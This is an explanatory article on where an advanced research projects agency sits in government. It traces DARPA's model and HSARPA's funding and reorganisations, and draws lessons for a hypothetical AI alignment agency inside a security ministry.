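# Where an ARPA sits in government: HSARPA, ARPA-H and an AI alignment agency in a security ministry

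## What is an ARPA, and what does its place in government decide?

An ARPA (advanced research projects agency) is a small public funder of high-risk research. It hires scientists and engineers as programme managers for a few years each, and they decide which outside teams to pay, what to ask of them and when to stop paying them. The name and design come from DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the US Department of Defense created in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet launch of the first Sputnik satellite. Work that DARPA paid for led to the internet, stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress. Other parts of the US government have tried to copy DARPA.

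One copy is HSARPA, the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency, which Congress authorised in 2002 inside the new Department of Homeland Security. The common view is that the department's immediate needs absorbed it. Another is ARPA-H, for health, which first received money in March 2022 amid a dispute over whether it belonged inside the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. In both cases suspicion fell on the parent body, meaning the ministry, department or larger agency in which an ARPA legally sits. How far that suspicion is right matters to anyone who would put an ARPA for AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend) inside a security ministry, meaning one responsible for defence, intelligence or internal security. Such an agency is still hypothetical, so HSARPA and ARPA-H are better sources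 of evidence.

### From a manager's idea to a contract

DARPA has more than 200 government employees, about 100 of them programme managers. The managers come from universities, companies and other agencies and generally stay three to five years, so about a quarter leave each year. The turnover is deliberate, because a short term gives managers a reason to work quickly. But the Congressional Research Service reports complaints that new managers duplicate earlier work nobody remembers, and that past and present managers find their successors in the same network of researchers.

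A manager's main job is to build a programme. Cheney and Van Atta (2019), in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, traced how nine programmes came about. Usually, the Defense Department suggests what would be useful and researchers suggest what is becoming possible. The manager turns these ideas into a set of projects whose goals are hard but reachable within a fixed time and budget. Sometimes small trial awards, called seedlings, fund tests of the central idea first. The head of the manager's office and then DARPA's director must approve the programme.

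To win that approval, the manager has to answer the Heilmeier Catechism, eight questions that George Heilmeier drew up from his career in industrial research and his time as DARPA's director (1975–1977). In paraphrase of DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, they run:

1. What are you trying to do, in plain words?
2. How do people do it now, and where does that fall short?
3. What is new here, and why should it work?
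4. Who cares, and what changes if you succeed?
5. What could go wrong?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which mid-term and final "exams" will show whether it has worked?

A parent body can most easily change an ARPA's work through the question "Who cares?" Managers can propose things that no working unit has asked for if the director accepts the answer "nobody yet, but they will", but not if the answer has to name a unit that is waiting for the product.

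An ARPA programme manager sets milestones before the work starts, and a team that misses them can lose its money to a more promising project. When a new manager concluded that DARPA's F-6 satellite programme would probably miss its objectives, DARPA halted the first contractor's work and restructured the programme, according to Bonvillian and Van Atta's *ARPA-E and DARPA*. Even a programme that goes well typically ends when its manager leaves, according to DARPA's 2016 page *Commitment to Small Businesses*.

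Standard government contracts are a poor fit for this way of working, so DARPA has had the power since 1989 to use "other transactions". Congress did not define the term, but it covers agreements other than standard contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. The government's procurement regulations do not apply to them, so the two sides can write terms to fit the project. This brings in companies that would otherwise stay away from government work.

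### The contrast with peer review

NIH awards most of its money by peer review, in which scientists propose their own projects and a committee of other scientists judges them. At the National Science Foundation, which funds research across the sciences, programme managers generally inherit existing programmes, must convene review panels, and choose projects mainly by the panels' rankings. A DARPA manager may ask outside experts for advice but is free to ignore it.

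The argument for doing without the panel is that committees are cautious. A proposal that half the reviewers love and half think absurd will tend to score below one they all find sound. Bonvillian and Van Atta argue that peer review tends to reject riskier proposals once more than four applicants compete for each award. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)* (2023) refers only to "some evidence" that review by consensus underfunds risky work that could bring large benefits.

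Giving managers discretion has also led to bad projects. In the 1970s, DARPA managers paid for research into telepathy as a means of espionage. The agency also supported a mechanical elephant for transport in the jungles of Vietnam, which one director called a "damn fool" project and ended before Congress could look into it. Supporters of the model would argue that an agency has to risk such failures to produce something like the internet, and they may be right. Either way, an ARPA depends on the judgement of a few people, so it matters a great deal who can overrule them.

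### The parts of placement

The placement of an ARPA has at least six parts, and a government can set each separately. Debates about where to put an ARPA tend to oversimplify this into a choice between inside and outside.

An agency's legal home is the body it belongs to on paper. Its reporting line runs to the official its director answers to. The two can differ. ARPA-H, for example, is legally part of NIH, but its director reports to the health secretary rather than to the head of NIH. An organisation chart that shows only the legal home would therefore mislead readers about who can give ARPA-H orders.

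An ARPA's place in government also affects how secure its funding is. DARPA shares a defence-wide research account with 19 other organisations, though specific lines within that account fund its activities. In the 2021 fiscal year it had $3.5 billion, about a fifth of what the defence department spent on science and technology. A ring-fenced budget gives stronger protection, because the legislature appropriates the money to the agency by name and the parent organisation cannot spend it on anything else. Without one, a parent that supports its ARPA's independence in principle can still cut its funding in a bad year.

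Hiring and contracting powers determine whether a programme manager's discretion has any practical effect. In 1998 Congress let DARPA hire scientists and engineers directly from outside government, for terms of up to six years and at higher pay than civil service rules would allow. Congress repeatedly extended this "experimental" programme, then made it permanent in the defence authorisation act for 2017 and raised the number of posts from 100 to 140 in 2019. An ARPA without these powers must recruit at its parent organisation's speed and from the people that organisation usually attracts.

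A new agency can save a good deal of time by having its parent provide shared services such as IT and background checks. ARPA-H's first director, Renee Wegrzyn, said publicly that NIH's help with both had freed her team to concentrate on hiring programme managers and starting programmes. However, this arrangement makes the agency depend on its parent for things it needs every day.

The last part is physical location. Congress barred ARPA-H from NIH's campus, on the theory that people who work in the same place pick up each other's habits.

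### DARPA inside the Pentagon

DARPA shows that an agency can be part of a very large ministry and still be separate from the branches that do the ministry's daily work. Its founders explicitly separated it from the research organisations of the army, navy and air force. Its managers do not have to follow formal military requirements, the detailed specifications that a weapons system must meet before the services will buy it. This shields them from operational demand, the pressure from a parent organisation's working units for products that meet their present needs.

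The stealth aircraft is the standard example, and Cheney and Van Atta's account is detailed enough to show what separation did and did not achieve. In 1974 Chuck Myers, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, suggested to DARPA's Robert Moore a combat aircraft that would be hard to detect by radar. Moore took up the idea. By the summer of 1975 Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs, and DARPA wanted to build a full-scale prototype. Heilmeier refused to go ahead without the Air Force's support. The Air Force saw little value in the plane because it expected stealth to reduce performance too much and had its own priorities, above all the fighter that became the F-16.

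Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, took the problem to General David Jones, the Air Force chief of staff. They agreed that the Air Force would support the prototype as long as the money did not come from existing Air Force programmes. Work began in 1976 and led to the F-117A. Because DARPA was separate from the Air Force, it could start a project the Air Force did not want, but it needed an official senior enough to bargain with a general to get the Air Force to accept it.

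The official to whom DARPA's director reports has changed over the years. By 2021 the director reported through a deputy to the under secretary for research and engineering, two steps below the secretary. In January 2026 the renamed Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), a memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth, made the under secretary, Emil Michael, sole chief technology officer with power to set technical direction for the whole department. DARPA already answered to Michael's office, as Breaking Defense (2026) noted, so its reporting line did not change. But Hegseth added a review of DARPA's strategy and portfolio, first within 180 days and then every year, to ensure that each organisation "earns its place through demonstrated impact on warfighting advantage". In testimony that May, Michael (2026) described his office's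 task as setting technology priorities for "the entire defense enterprise".

It is hard to know how much this will matter. Hegseth also promised the agencies that carry out the work "operational independence" and accepted that some efforts will take years. A light annual review might change nothing, but a heavy one would subject DARPA to operational demands from above, even with its legal place in the department and its separation from the services unchanged.

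### Island and bridge

Bonvillian and Van Atta argue that a new research agency needs the combination the stealth story suggests: an "island", where its staff can experiment away from rival offices and their rules, and a "bridge" back to a senior decision-maker who can protect its money and independence. Their leading example outside defence is ARPA-E, the energy department's ARPA, which began one block from the department's headquarters with the energy secretary as its patron. DARPA works on the early stages of innovation and does not buy weapons in quantity, so it also needs the bridge to reach allies who can get its results into use.

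This account may well be right, but the evidence for it is thinner than its popularity suggests. Bonvillian and Van Atta drew on DARPA's history and on what ARPA-E's staff told them. They wrote in 2011, about two years after ARPA-E received its first money, which was too early to know whether its projects would change the energy industry. They acknowledge that they describe DARPA "on a good day" and that its imitators have had a mixed history. Cheney and Van Atta's nine cases are not a random sample. Most rest on a single interview plus background documents, and several interviewees thought their own programme untypical.

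These sources are also not independent of one another. Van Atta co-wrote both studies, and the Congressional Research Service cites him when it says that DARPA's position and its ties to senior officials have helped it stay independent. *Island + Bridge* (Sen, 2017) has a different author and adds a third agency, the Advanced Technology Program, but its evidence also consists of qualitative accounts of how managers work.

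A second argument comes from *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018), by Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs and Anna Goldstein. The Congressional Research Service relies on the paper in its report on ARPA-H for the claim that independence is a key component of the ARPA model, because the agency needs it to form its own mission and culture, just as managers need autonomy to choose and fund projects. The paper analyses how the model works and where it fits. It does not compare ARPAs that differed only in their independence, and there are probably too few ARPAs for anyone to do so.

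The two arguments differ slightly on how close an ARPA should be to its parent. If independence is a component of the model, every instruction from the parent weakens the model. On the island-and-bridge account, some closeness is worth having if it is to the right person. The risk is that a relationship with a particular secretary ends when that secretary leaves office.

### Research that may have no early product

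AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are hard to supervise, for instance because they do more work than people can check or work that people are not competent to judge. The field covers methods for training such systems and for finding out whether the training has worked.

Such research may go years without producing anything a ministry could use. Some of it concerns systems more capable than any that exist, so researchers must test their methods on stand-ins and argue about how far the results carry over. Showing that a promising way of supervising an AI system fails is useful, but it gives an operating unit nothing to install. It is also unclear what Heilmeier's final exam would look like for research meant to show that a system would not misbehave in circumstances nobody has yet met.

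None of this would disqualify the subject at DARPA, where research is generally long-term, often starts before the military need is clear, and seldom gives immediate, tangible results. The ARPA model itself poses the harder problem. Bonvillian and Van Atta point out that program managers' three-year terms make ARPA-E give up much long-term research, because managers choose projects that can reach a prototype before they leave. Managers at a hypothetical alignment agency with the same terms would face that pressure whether the agency was in any ministry or outside one.

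DARPA has sometimes kept a theme going beyond its usual time limits by passing it from one manager to the next. Its work on computing, which J. C. R. Licklider began in the 1960s, ran for decades. But this depends on directors wanting to continue. Between 2003 and 2008 DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, substantially cut its funding for university computer science, despite loud protests from the field. He applied DARPA's own standard, arguing that the work was no longer risky enough or likely enough to produce major results.

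## What did Congress set up when it created HSARPA?

Congress created HSARPA in section 307 of the Homeland Security Act of November 2002, the law that assembled the Department of Homeland Security from parts of other agencies. The section, about a page long in the U.S. Code, provides for a director, a research fund and hiring powers borrowed from DARPA, and it authorised $500 million for the fund's first year. On paper, that is most of what an ARPA needs, but Congress seems never to have given the fund any money of its own, and officials outside HSARPA largely decided what its programme managers would work on.

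### The terms of section 307

The secretary of homeland security appoints HSARPA's director, who reports to the under secretary for science and technology. The under secretary heads the Science and Technology Directorate (S&T Directorate), the department's main research organisation and HSARPA's parent body. This reporting line is no longer than DARPA's, so its length would not explain any initial weakness relative to DARPA.

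The director's main job is to run the Acceleration Fund for Research and Development of Homeland Security Technologies, which exists to pay companies, universities and research centres. Congress gave the Fund three purposes in 2002, here in paraphrase:

1. to support basic and applied research that promotes "revolutionary changes" in homeland security technology;
2. to advance the development, testing and deployment of critical technologies;
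3. to speed up the prototyping and deployment of technologies that address the country's vulnerabilities.

(In 2015 Congress added a fourth, research on technology for investigating child exploitation.)

The first purpose resembles DARPA's. The other two are mostly about getting equipment into use, and both include the word "deployment". Congress did not say how much of the money should go to each purpose. Morgan (2003), in *Research and Development in the Department of Homeland Security*, a briefing for members of Congress, noted that the act gave little guidance on the balance and that the department had already said it would focus on relatively near-term, highly applied work. An under secretary could spend almost everything on prototypes and deployment and still comply with section 307. Quick results were part of HSARPA's legal purpose, so it is hard to argue that the department diverted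 the agency from that purpose.

Congress also tied some of the Fund's money to the Coast Guard, one of the department's components, or operating units. Until the 2005 fiscal year, at least 10 percent of the Fund's authorised money was for research on port and coastal surveillance, under a joint agreement with the head of the Coast Guard. The research was meant to reduce the Coast Guard's need to pull ships, aircraft and crews from other duties to guard ports. Congress authorised this share for the under secretary, not for HSARPA's director. Morgan put the share at about $35 million in the 2004 budget request, when the Coast Guard was asking for only $22 million for its own research. So before HSARPA had a director, the Coast Guard could already expect more research money through the Fund than through its own budget.

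Several smaller provisions gave power to people above HSARPA or beside it. The act extended DARPA's special hiring powers to HSARPA, with first terms of up to five years, but gave those powers to the secretary. Awards from the Fund had to be competitive and "merit-reviewed", a looser standard than peer review that could leave a programme manager a good deal of freedom. However, the under secretary was responsible for the department's merit-review guidelines. A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code let other under secretaries continue their own research if they coordinated it through the S&T Directorate. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, requested $75 million for research in 2004 on that basis.

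The director got one power that resembled DARPA's. He could invite proposals to address vulnerabilities he had identified himself, without waiting for a component to ask. He could have used this power to start an independent research programme if he had had the money.

The act did not settle how the S&T Directorate should work internally. Each under secretary reorganised it to fit a different vision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DHS S&T Directorate* (2014). Section 307 therefore protected HSARPA's existence and its director's reporting line, but an under secretary could change almost everything about its daily work without going back to Congress.

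### A fund without an appropriation

Section 307 authorised $500 million for the Fund in the 2003 fiscal year and "such sums as may be necessary" afterwards. An authorisation permits spending, but Congress provides the money through a separate appropriation, usually passed each year. The budget documents show no sign that it passed one for the Fund.

In its request for 2004, the department put the Fund at $350 million, nearly half of the $803 million it wanted for the S&T Directorate. But it also divided the directorate's work into seven portfolios, such as biological countermeasures and standards. These add up to about $799 million, so the $350 million cannot have been additional money. Morgan explained that HSARPA was "not a separate program" and would manage work that belonged to the portfolios.

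Congress followed the same approach. The final bill for 2004 put $874 million into one account for the directorate's research, development, acquisition and operations, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP 2003). This was 58 percent more than the year before. AIP also reported that House appropriators described HSARPA as "part of the Science and Technology program" and listed rapid prototyping among its tasks.

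The later record supports the same conclusion. *The DHS Directorate of Science and Technology* (Shea and Morgan 2009) compiles the directorate's budgets from its own submissions and from congressional reports. The table below gives, in millions of dollars, the totals and the budgets of the three portfolios most relevant to HSARPA's mixed purposes. The 2006 total excludes a new nuclear detection office that shared the directorate's funding that year.

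| Fiscal year | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&T Directorate, total | 553.5 | 918.2 | 1,115.5 | 1,184.1 |
| Emerging threats | 16.8 | 21.0 | 10.8 | 8.0 |
| Support to components | none | 34.0 | 54.7 | 80.0 |
| Rapid prototyping | 33.0 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 35.0 |
| Acceleration Fund | no line | no line | no line | no line |

In all four years, the portfolios, other named items and management costs add up to the whole total, within rounding, so nothing is left over for a separate appropriation to the Fund. An appropriations act could still have reserved part of the account for the Fund in a clause not shown in these tables, but the way the directorate handled its money makes that unlikely.

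HSARPA therefore had no ring-fenced budget, or even the specific budget lines that DARPA has. A member of Congress could not have told from the directorate's budget whether HSARPA's funding had gone up or down.

The portfolios' budgets also give a rough idea of priorities. The description of the emerging threats portfolio came closest to the Fund's first purpose, since the directorate meant it to produce "revolutionary technologies" against dangers nobody had yet seen. Its budget fell by more than half between 2004 and 2006, while the budget for support to components more than doubled. This shows that the "support to components" label was easier to fund, but it is weak evidence about research quality. Ambitious projects could also fit in the much larger biological portfolio, and the directorate described its support to components as giving priority to high-risk research that might not otherwise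 happen.

### Who chose the projects

Until 2006 the S&T Directorate had four main offices, whose heads reported directly to the under secretary. One office planned the research and held the budget. Another managed research inside government, and a third handled systems engineering. HSARPA, the fourth, managed research by outside companies and universities.

Portfolio managers in the planning office controlled the money for each subject. An HSARPA programme manager running a project on detecting anthrax, for example, would have reported to HSARPA's director but depended for funding on the portfolio manager for biological countermeasures. The portfolio manager had only indirect authority over the people who spent the money. According to Shea and Morgan, the two chains of authority met only in the office of the under secretary.

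They saw some advantages in this. A portfolio manager could move money between government laboratories and outside teams, depending on which was better placed to do the work. HSARPA managed parts of several portfolios, so it could notice when work in one would help another. But they thought the arrangement made management and oversight harder, and many in Congress found it confusing.

A 2003 interview with HSARPA's deputy director, Jane Alexander, who had been deputy director of DARPA for three years, explains how a project was supposed to start. According to *Homeland Security Research Develops*, published by AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, portfolio managers first asked the department's "customers", including the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the border agencies, what they could not yet do. The managers then assessed the threats, ranked the needs and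 helped to decide whether government laboratories or outsiders should do the work. HSARPA handled the projects that went to outsiders.

This was very different from DARPA, because at HSARPA another office had usually answered Heilmeier's question "Who cares?" before the programme manager was involved. Alexander advised companies not to send unsolicited proposals, because they could spend a lot of time on something that matched no existing requirement. She thought the agency might later set up a process for revolutionary ideas.

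Still, she made a reasonable case for the design. DARPA often proves that a technology works and then waits years for one of the armed services to adopt it. By then the technology may be obsolete, or the service may have other priorities. HSARPA would keep the portfolio managers informed from the start. Once it had shown that a radical idea was feasible, a portfolio manager could drop weaker projects to make room for it. Until then, HSARPA could hold on to the idea. This might well have shortened the path from prototype to use, which was the hardest part for stealth aircraft. The weak point is early funding. If portfolio managers controlled the research money, as Shea and Morgan describe, a project that none of them wanted yet had no obvious source of funds.

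Alexander also identified what is probably the most important difference between the two agencies. DARPA is the part of the Pentagon's research system responsible for revolutionary change, whereas HSARPA was "the external funding arm" for the whole department's technology needs. DARPA can turn down a request for a slightly better radio because the army has its own research organisation to deal with it. If HSARPA had turned down a similar request, no other office in the directorate would have had the job of paying a company to do the work. Congress and the department had given HSARPA most of the duties of an ordinary research and procurement office, despite its ARPA name.

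### The first year of work

HSARPA started slowly. The administration had planned to name a director as soon as possible after 24 January 2003, but Morgan reported that in June it had still not announced anyone. That summer Alexander was looking for programme managers and expected to start with 20 to 35, compared with about 100 at DARPA.

She also thought HSARPA might receive more than half of the roughly $1 billion proposed for homeland security research in 2004. How much money it managed is unclear, because the budget tables sort spending by subject rather than by the office in charge.

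Charles McQueary, the first under secretary for science and technology, gave the fullest description of HSARPA's early work in his February 2004 testimony, transcribed in the House Select Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Science and Technology Budget Hearing for Fiscal Year 2005* (2005). He said the whole directorate, of which HSARPA was one part, had grown from 87 people, 53 of them from a radiation laboratory in New York, to about 212. By then HSARPA had issued two broad calls for proposals and another for small businesses, and it had started research on the next generation of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear detectors.

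HSARPA had little control over some of the money it handled. In both 2003 and 2004, the directorate sent $30 million through HSARPA to the Technical Support Working Group, an existing interagency body, to look for technologies in 50 areas of need. HSARPA's role was to monitor the projects. In 2003, the $30 million took up nearly all of the $33 million in the rapid prototyping portfolio. The portfolio also paid for HAWKEYE, a coastal surveillance test site in south Florida that HSARPA supported with the Coast Guard. The Coast Guard could try out new sensors and communications there during real operations.

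McQueary told the committee that the department's operational components were "my customers". Jim Turner, the committee's senior Democrat, praised his progress but objected that the directorate had chosen short-term development over longer-term research. Turner called the urge to get nearly finished products into the field understandable, and it was, less than three years after the attacks of September 2001. The directorate had already put air samplers that detect anthrax and other pathogens in about 30 cities.

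Those samplers, called BioWatch, also show that urgent work and ambitious research can go together. Alexander said staff had to drive to each sampler every day, collect its filter and take it to a laboratory. A better sampler would analyse the air on the spot and send the result to a monitoring centre. Beyond that, researchers could look for a way to monitor much wider areas. She said work was under way at all three levels. "It's not fair to characterize the strategy as only near-term," she said, though she also ruled out asking customers to wait ten years for all the results.

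### Bolka's 10 percent

David Bolka, HSARPA's first director, was a retired Navy man who had worked at Bell Laboratories and Lucent Technologies and described HSARPA as his third startup. In January 2004 he told Government Executive that the agency's name was "a little bit of an unfortunate title" because it made everyone think of DARPA. He said only about 10 percent of HSARPA's work was comparable to DARPA's. The article, *Homeland Security research agency has lofty vision*, also reported that the S&T Directorate as a whole was putting about 90 percent of its resources into immediate problems.

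These are round numbers from an interview, and nobody explained how they were calculated, but they fit Alexander's statement a few months earlier that most of HSARPA's funding would go to current operational needs. Ten percent of the $350 million in the 2004 request would have been $35 million, the same as the Coast Guard's guaranteed minimum.

Bolka expected the share of forward-looking research to change in four or five years (2008 or 2009). He planned to build a working organisation first, with sound procedures and good people, and thought this would lead to "something similar to DARPA". A sensible argument for that order is that a new agency may not survive its first bad budget if it starts with ten-year projects, and may find it easier to ask for patience later if it helps the Coast Guard right away.

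But the plan depended on a later director. Bolka expected to stay three or four years and leave before HSARPA began to spend heavily on the future. Neither section 307 nor the budget required the department to raise the 10 percent. In 2006, before Bolka had expected the spending to shift, a new under secretary reorganised the directorate and greatly reduced HSARPA's scope.

### The staff who left

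Bonvillian (2019), in *IARPA*, a chapter about the intelligence agencies' ARPA, gives a bleaker account of these years. He writes that the department never adequately established HSARPA and did not let it be a separate operating unit within the S&T Directorate, and that it was instead "subsumed within a more traditional budget and policy office". He adds that much of the early staff, which included many people from DARPA, left in frustration.

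Bonvillian's description is more accurate about who had the power than about the formal structure. On the organisation chart, HSARPA was separate from the planning and budget office, and its head reported directly to the under secretary. But if the planning office sets the requirements and controls the money, that separation makes little practical difference.

The departures are harder to check. Bonvillian mentions them in one paragraph without citing a source, and says he does not evaluate HSARPA because of its operational problems. He does not say how many people left or when. None of those who left seems to have published an explanation. Alexander gave her interview before HSARPA had begun to fund outside proposals, and she sounded excited about the job. She called the agency "an experiment" and said that one of the things it would have to work out was how to mix revolutionary and evolutionary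 work. Steven Buchsbaum, a former DARPA programme manager who helped to launch HSARPA, comments on the need to publish data from failed projects in an article by The Learning Agency about how ARPA programmes fail. He does not discuss why people left HSARPA.

Bonvillian's account is still plausible, because people who had chosen their own programmes at DARPA would probably have disliked waiting for a portfolio manager to give them a requirement. But ARPA staff are supposed to leave after a few years, so without names and dates it is impossible to tell how much of the turnover at HSARPA was unusual.

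## How did HSARPA lose its separate role?

HSARPA had a clearly separate role for only about four years, from 2006 to 2010. Until 2006 it managed nearly all the research that the S&T Directorate bought from outside government, most of it conventional. Jay Cohen, who became under secretary that August, took this work away and left HSARPA with a small set of risky projects. In 2010 the next confirmed under secretary, Tara O'Toole, put most of the directorate's research under HSARPA, which again made its work hard to distinguish from the directorate's.

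### The complaints of 2006

In 2006 the Senate Appropriations Committee called the directorate "a rudderless ship" with no obvious way to recover. The House committee said the directorate had not explained how it supported the department's components, many of which doubted its value or did not know what it was. The House committee also said that the directorate had not delivered reports Congress had requested, and that the committee had seen no improvement in three years. Shea and Morgan quote both committees at length. The committees criticized the directorate's management and usefulness, not a lack of ambitious research.

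The directorate was also slow to spend its money. Cohen (2007) told House appropriators that it had committed 47 percent of that year's budget by March, up from 6 percent at the same point a year earlier. In 2007 Congress took back $126 million it had appropriated in earlier years. It was harder to argue that HSARPA needed more money for long-term work when the directorate had not spent what it already had.

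Meanwhile, the directorate lost one of its main subjects, radiological and nuclear threats. In 2005 a presidential directive moved this work to a new Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, which answered directly to the secretary. HSARPA therefore lost the portfolio that funded the nuclear detector research it had started. The directorate had received $123 million for this subject in 2005, and the new office received $481 million in 2007, although much of its work was operational. The House committee disliked the split but was unhappy enough with the directorate's management to accept it.

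The Transportation Security Administration nearly got its laboratory back too. The directorate had absorbed the administration's research in 2006, but the two could not agree on what the laboratory should study. The Senate committee proposed returning it, then dropped the proposal after the two sides signed an agreement in August, the month Cohen was confirmed.

### Organising by subject

Cohen had come from the Office of Naval Research, which funds research for the US Navy, and brought its emphasis on customers with him. In *Statement for the Record*, Cohen (2006) told a House subcommittee that the directorate "cannot be isolated and removed" from the components it served. He said scientists too often claimed to know what their customers needed. He called free-ranging research important but wanted the directorate's work to follow its customers' priorities.

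His main change was to organise research by subject instead of by who carried it out. He created six divisions:

- explosives
- chemical and biological threats
- command, control and interoperability, which included cyber security
- borders and maritime security
- human factors, meaning mostly social and behavioural research
- infrastructure and geophysical science

Each division funded and managed research in its field. A company with a new explosives detector could now go to the explosives division without first working out which office handled outside contracts and which held the budget.

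Three directors worked across the divisions. The director of research oversaw basic research, which Cohen expected to take more than eight years. The director of transition handled products that could reach components within three years. The director of innovation, who also headed HSARPA, ran the projects in between, most of which lasted two to five years. So even at its most ambitious, HSARPA did not run the directorate's longest-term research.

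HSARPA lost most of its work in the reorganisation, but its director did not move down the hierarchy. The director of innovation, as the post was called, was one of 12 heads of divisions and offices who all reported directly to the under secretary.

### Product teams led by the components

Cohen gave the components a formal part in choosing research through Integrated Product Teams, each covering a subject such as border security or cargo. Component representatives identified what their components could not yet do. The directorate's staff proposed technologies that might help, and acquisition or finance officials checked that the component had a plan to buy the result. The equipment's intended users also gave their views. The aim was to develop technology that the directorate could hand to a component's purchasing programme within three years.

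There were ten of these teams by March 2007. The heads of the Transportation Security Administration, the Secret Service and the Border Patrol each chaired one, according to Cohen. For fiscal year 2008, he requested $343 million for this near-term work, a little over half of the directorate's research budget, and $86 million for basic research.

The teams were a sensible response to the House committee's complaint. A component whose head had helped choose a project was less likely to ignore the result, and the finance officials could spot early if nobody had budgeted to buy it. Shea and Morgan report that Congress and other observers generally preferred the teams to the directorate's earlier ways of setting priorities. In 2007 the Senate committee that had called the directorate a rudderless ship said it was pleased with its rapid progress.

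The product teams were made up largely of customers and purchasing officials, who had little reason to choose research that might take ten years or lead nowhere. Local police and fire departments had to rely on the components to speak for them to the teams, though Cohen set up a separate programme through which these departments could request equipment. HSARPA's innovation budget was separate from the product teams' money, so it was the natural source of money for projects that no component had requested.

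### HSARPA's projects under Cohen

HSARPA ran two programmes with this budget. Homeland Innovative Prototypical Solutions was meant to produce working prototypes of "game-changing" technologies in two to five years, at moderate to high risk. High Impact Technology Solutions took on riskier ideas and aimed only to show that they could work, within one to three years. HSARPA also managed the directorate's small-business research programme, which was funded from a compulsory share of other research budgets.

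By March 2007 HSARPA had asked companies and researchers for proposals on detecting tunnels, securing shipping containers and building a mobile laboratory for research on screening people. It was preparing six more calls, including some on protecting infrastructure and detecting hostile intent. These problems were hard, but the components already had them. Because both programmes had such short timelines, Cohen expected them to respond to the components' urgent needs.

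He also said that the six divisions would carry out all the projects. HSARPA, which before 2006 had managed projects with money that other offices controlled, now had its own money but no longer ran the projects. A tunnel detector could start with a call from HSARPA and then depend on staff in the borders division, who had their own programmes and customers. This arrangement may have helped successful prototypes get adopted, but it fell short of DARPA's, in which the manager who designs a programme also runs it.

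HSARPA's budget was the larger problem. Cohen asked for $59.9 million for the two programmes in 2008, excluding the small-business money. The table compares that request with what Congress appropriated, using Cohen's testimony and Shea and Morgan's budget history. Figures are in millions of dollars, and the totals include lines not listed.

| Budget line, fiscal year 2008 | Requested | Appropriated |
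|---|---|---|
| Innovation (HSARPA) | 59.9 | 33.0 |
| Chemical and biological | 228.9 | 208.0 |
| Explosives | 63.7 | 77.7 |
| Infrastructure and geophysical | 24.0 | 64.5 |
| University programmes | 38.7 | 49.3 |
| S&T Directorate, total | 799.1 | 830.3 |

Congress gave the directorate $31 million more than it had requested but cut HSARPA's budget line by 45 percent. No other line lost more than about 10 percent. Cohen had asked for more high-risk research than Congress was willing to fund, so the pressure towards lower-risk research came from Congress as well as the department.

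The innovation line was $38 million in 2007 and $33 million in both 2008 and 2009. The 2009 amount was 3.5 percent of the directorate's budget. The administration requested $44 million for 2010, which would have been 4.5 percent. These figures exclude federal staff salaries, which a separate account covered.

A small budget is a particular problem for high-risk research because most projects fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each project costs $5 million and has a one in ten chance of success. With $33 million, HSARPA could fund six projects, with a 47 percent chance of at least one success. With the $59.9 million that Cohen requested, it could almost fund twelve, which would raise the chance to about 72 percent. An agency that goes several years without a success may not get the money to keep trying. An expert quoted by Shea and Morgan told Congress to make sure Cohen failed often enough,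 and to hold him accountable if he did not.

Shea and Morgan wrote in 2009 that HSARPA now worked "more in the DARPA model". The Congressional Research Service agreed in a 2014 review that some of HSARPA's research had followed that model, but thought the agency had been too small to take on projects of DARPA's scope and significance.

HSARPA may not have been doing more ambitious research under Cohen than before. In 2004, Bolka compared 10 percent of its work to DARPA's. That share would have been worth about $35 million, roughly the same amount that HSARPA received under Cohen. The 2004 figure is a rough estimate, so the match may be a coincidence. But it is quite possible that Cohen removed the conventional work without adding much high-risk research.

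### The 2010 reversal

O'Toole replaced Cohen's structure with four groups. HSARPA became the largest research group, with six technical divisions and an office for classified projects. The other groups supported first responders, advised components on what to buy, and managed relations with universities and laboratories. HSARPA had previously accounted for a few percent of the directorate's budget. It now accounted for the "vast majority" of the directorate's research, according to the Congressional Research Service, which gives no exact share.

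Bonvillian sees this as an attempt to re-establish HSARPA, and the new structure partly supports this view. Under Cohen, HSARPA had depended on the divisions to carry out its projects. Now the divisions belonged to HSARPA, which should have made it easier for its director to start and sustain an ambitious programme.

The other reading is that O'Toole attached the HSARPA name to the directorate's ordinary applied research. This fits what HSARPA did afterwards. The Congressional Research Service found in 2014 that HSARPA did mostly conventional research with only moderate risk and had become more focused on getting technology into the field. The directorate's new ways of choosing projects also encouraged this kind of work.

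The directorate reviewed its portfolio every year. Each project manager described the project in writing and in a presentation, and a panel of directorate officials, component representatives and technical experts rated its likely impact and feasibility. The review helped the directorate find overlapping projects and stop weak ones, which an ARPA should also do. But likelihood of success was one of the criteria, so a project with a one in ten chance of success would be at a disadvantage. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might further reduce high-risk work and encourage a focus on short-term results.

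In 2011 the directorate also introduced Apex projects. Each began with an urgent problem identified by the head of a component, so an idea that no component wanted could not become an Apex project. The component head and the under secretary signed a charter, and teams from the two sides worked together until the technology was in use. Previously, the directorate had generally stopped at a prototype and left the component to adapt it. One early project, with the Secret Service, finished successfully, and another, with Customs and Border Protection, ended early by mutual agreement, but two cases are too few to judge the method.

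Even outside Apex, HSARPA matched its work to plans that the directorate had agreed with individual components. Managers developing a new technology also had to look for existing products that might work instead, a practice the directorate called "technology foraging". Components had put $128 million into the directorate's priority research since 2010. These arrangements were sensible for an applied research office with limited funds, but they left less room for programme managers to tell a component that it would one day need something it had not asked for.

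### Fewer projects and less money

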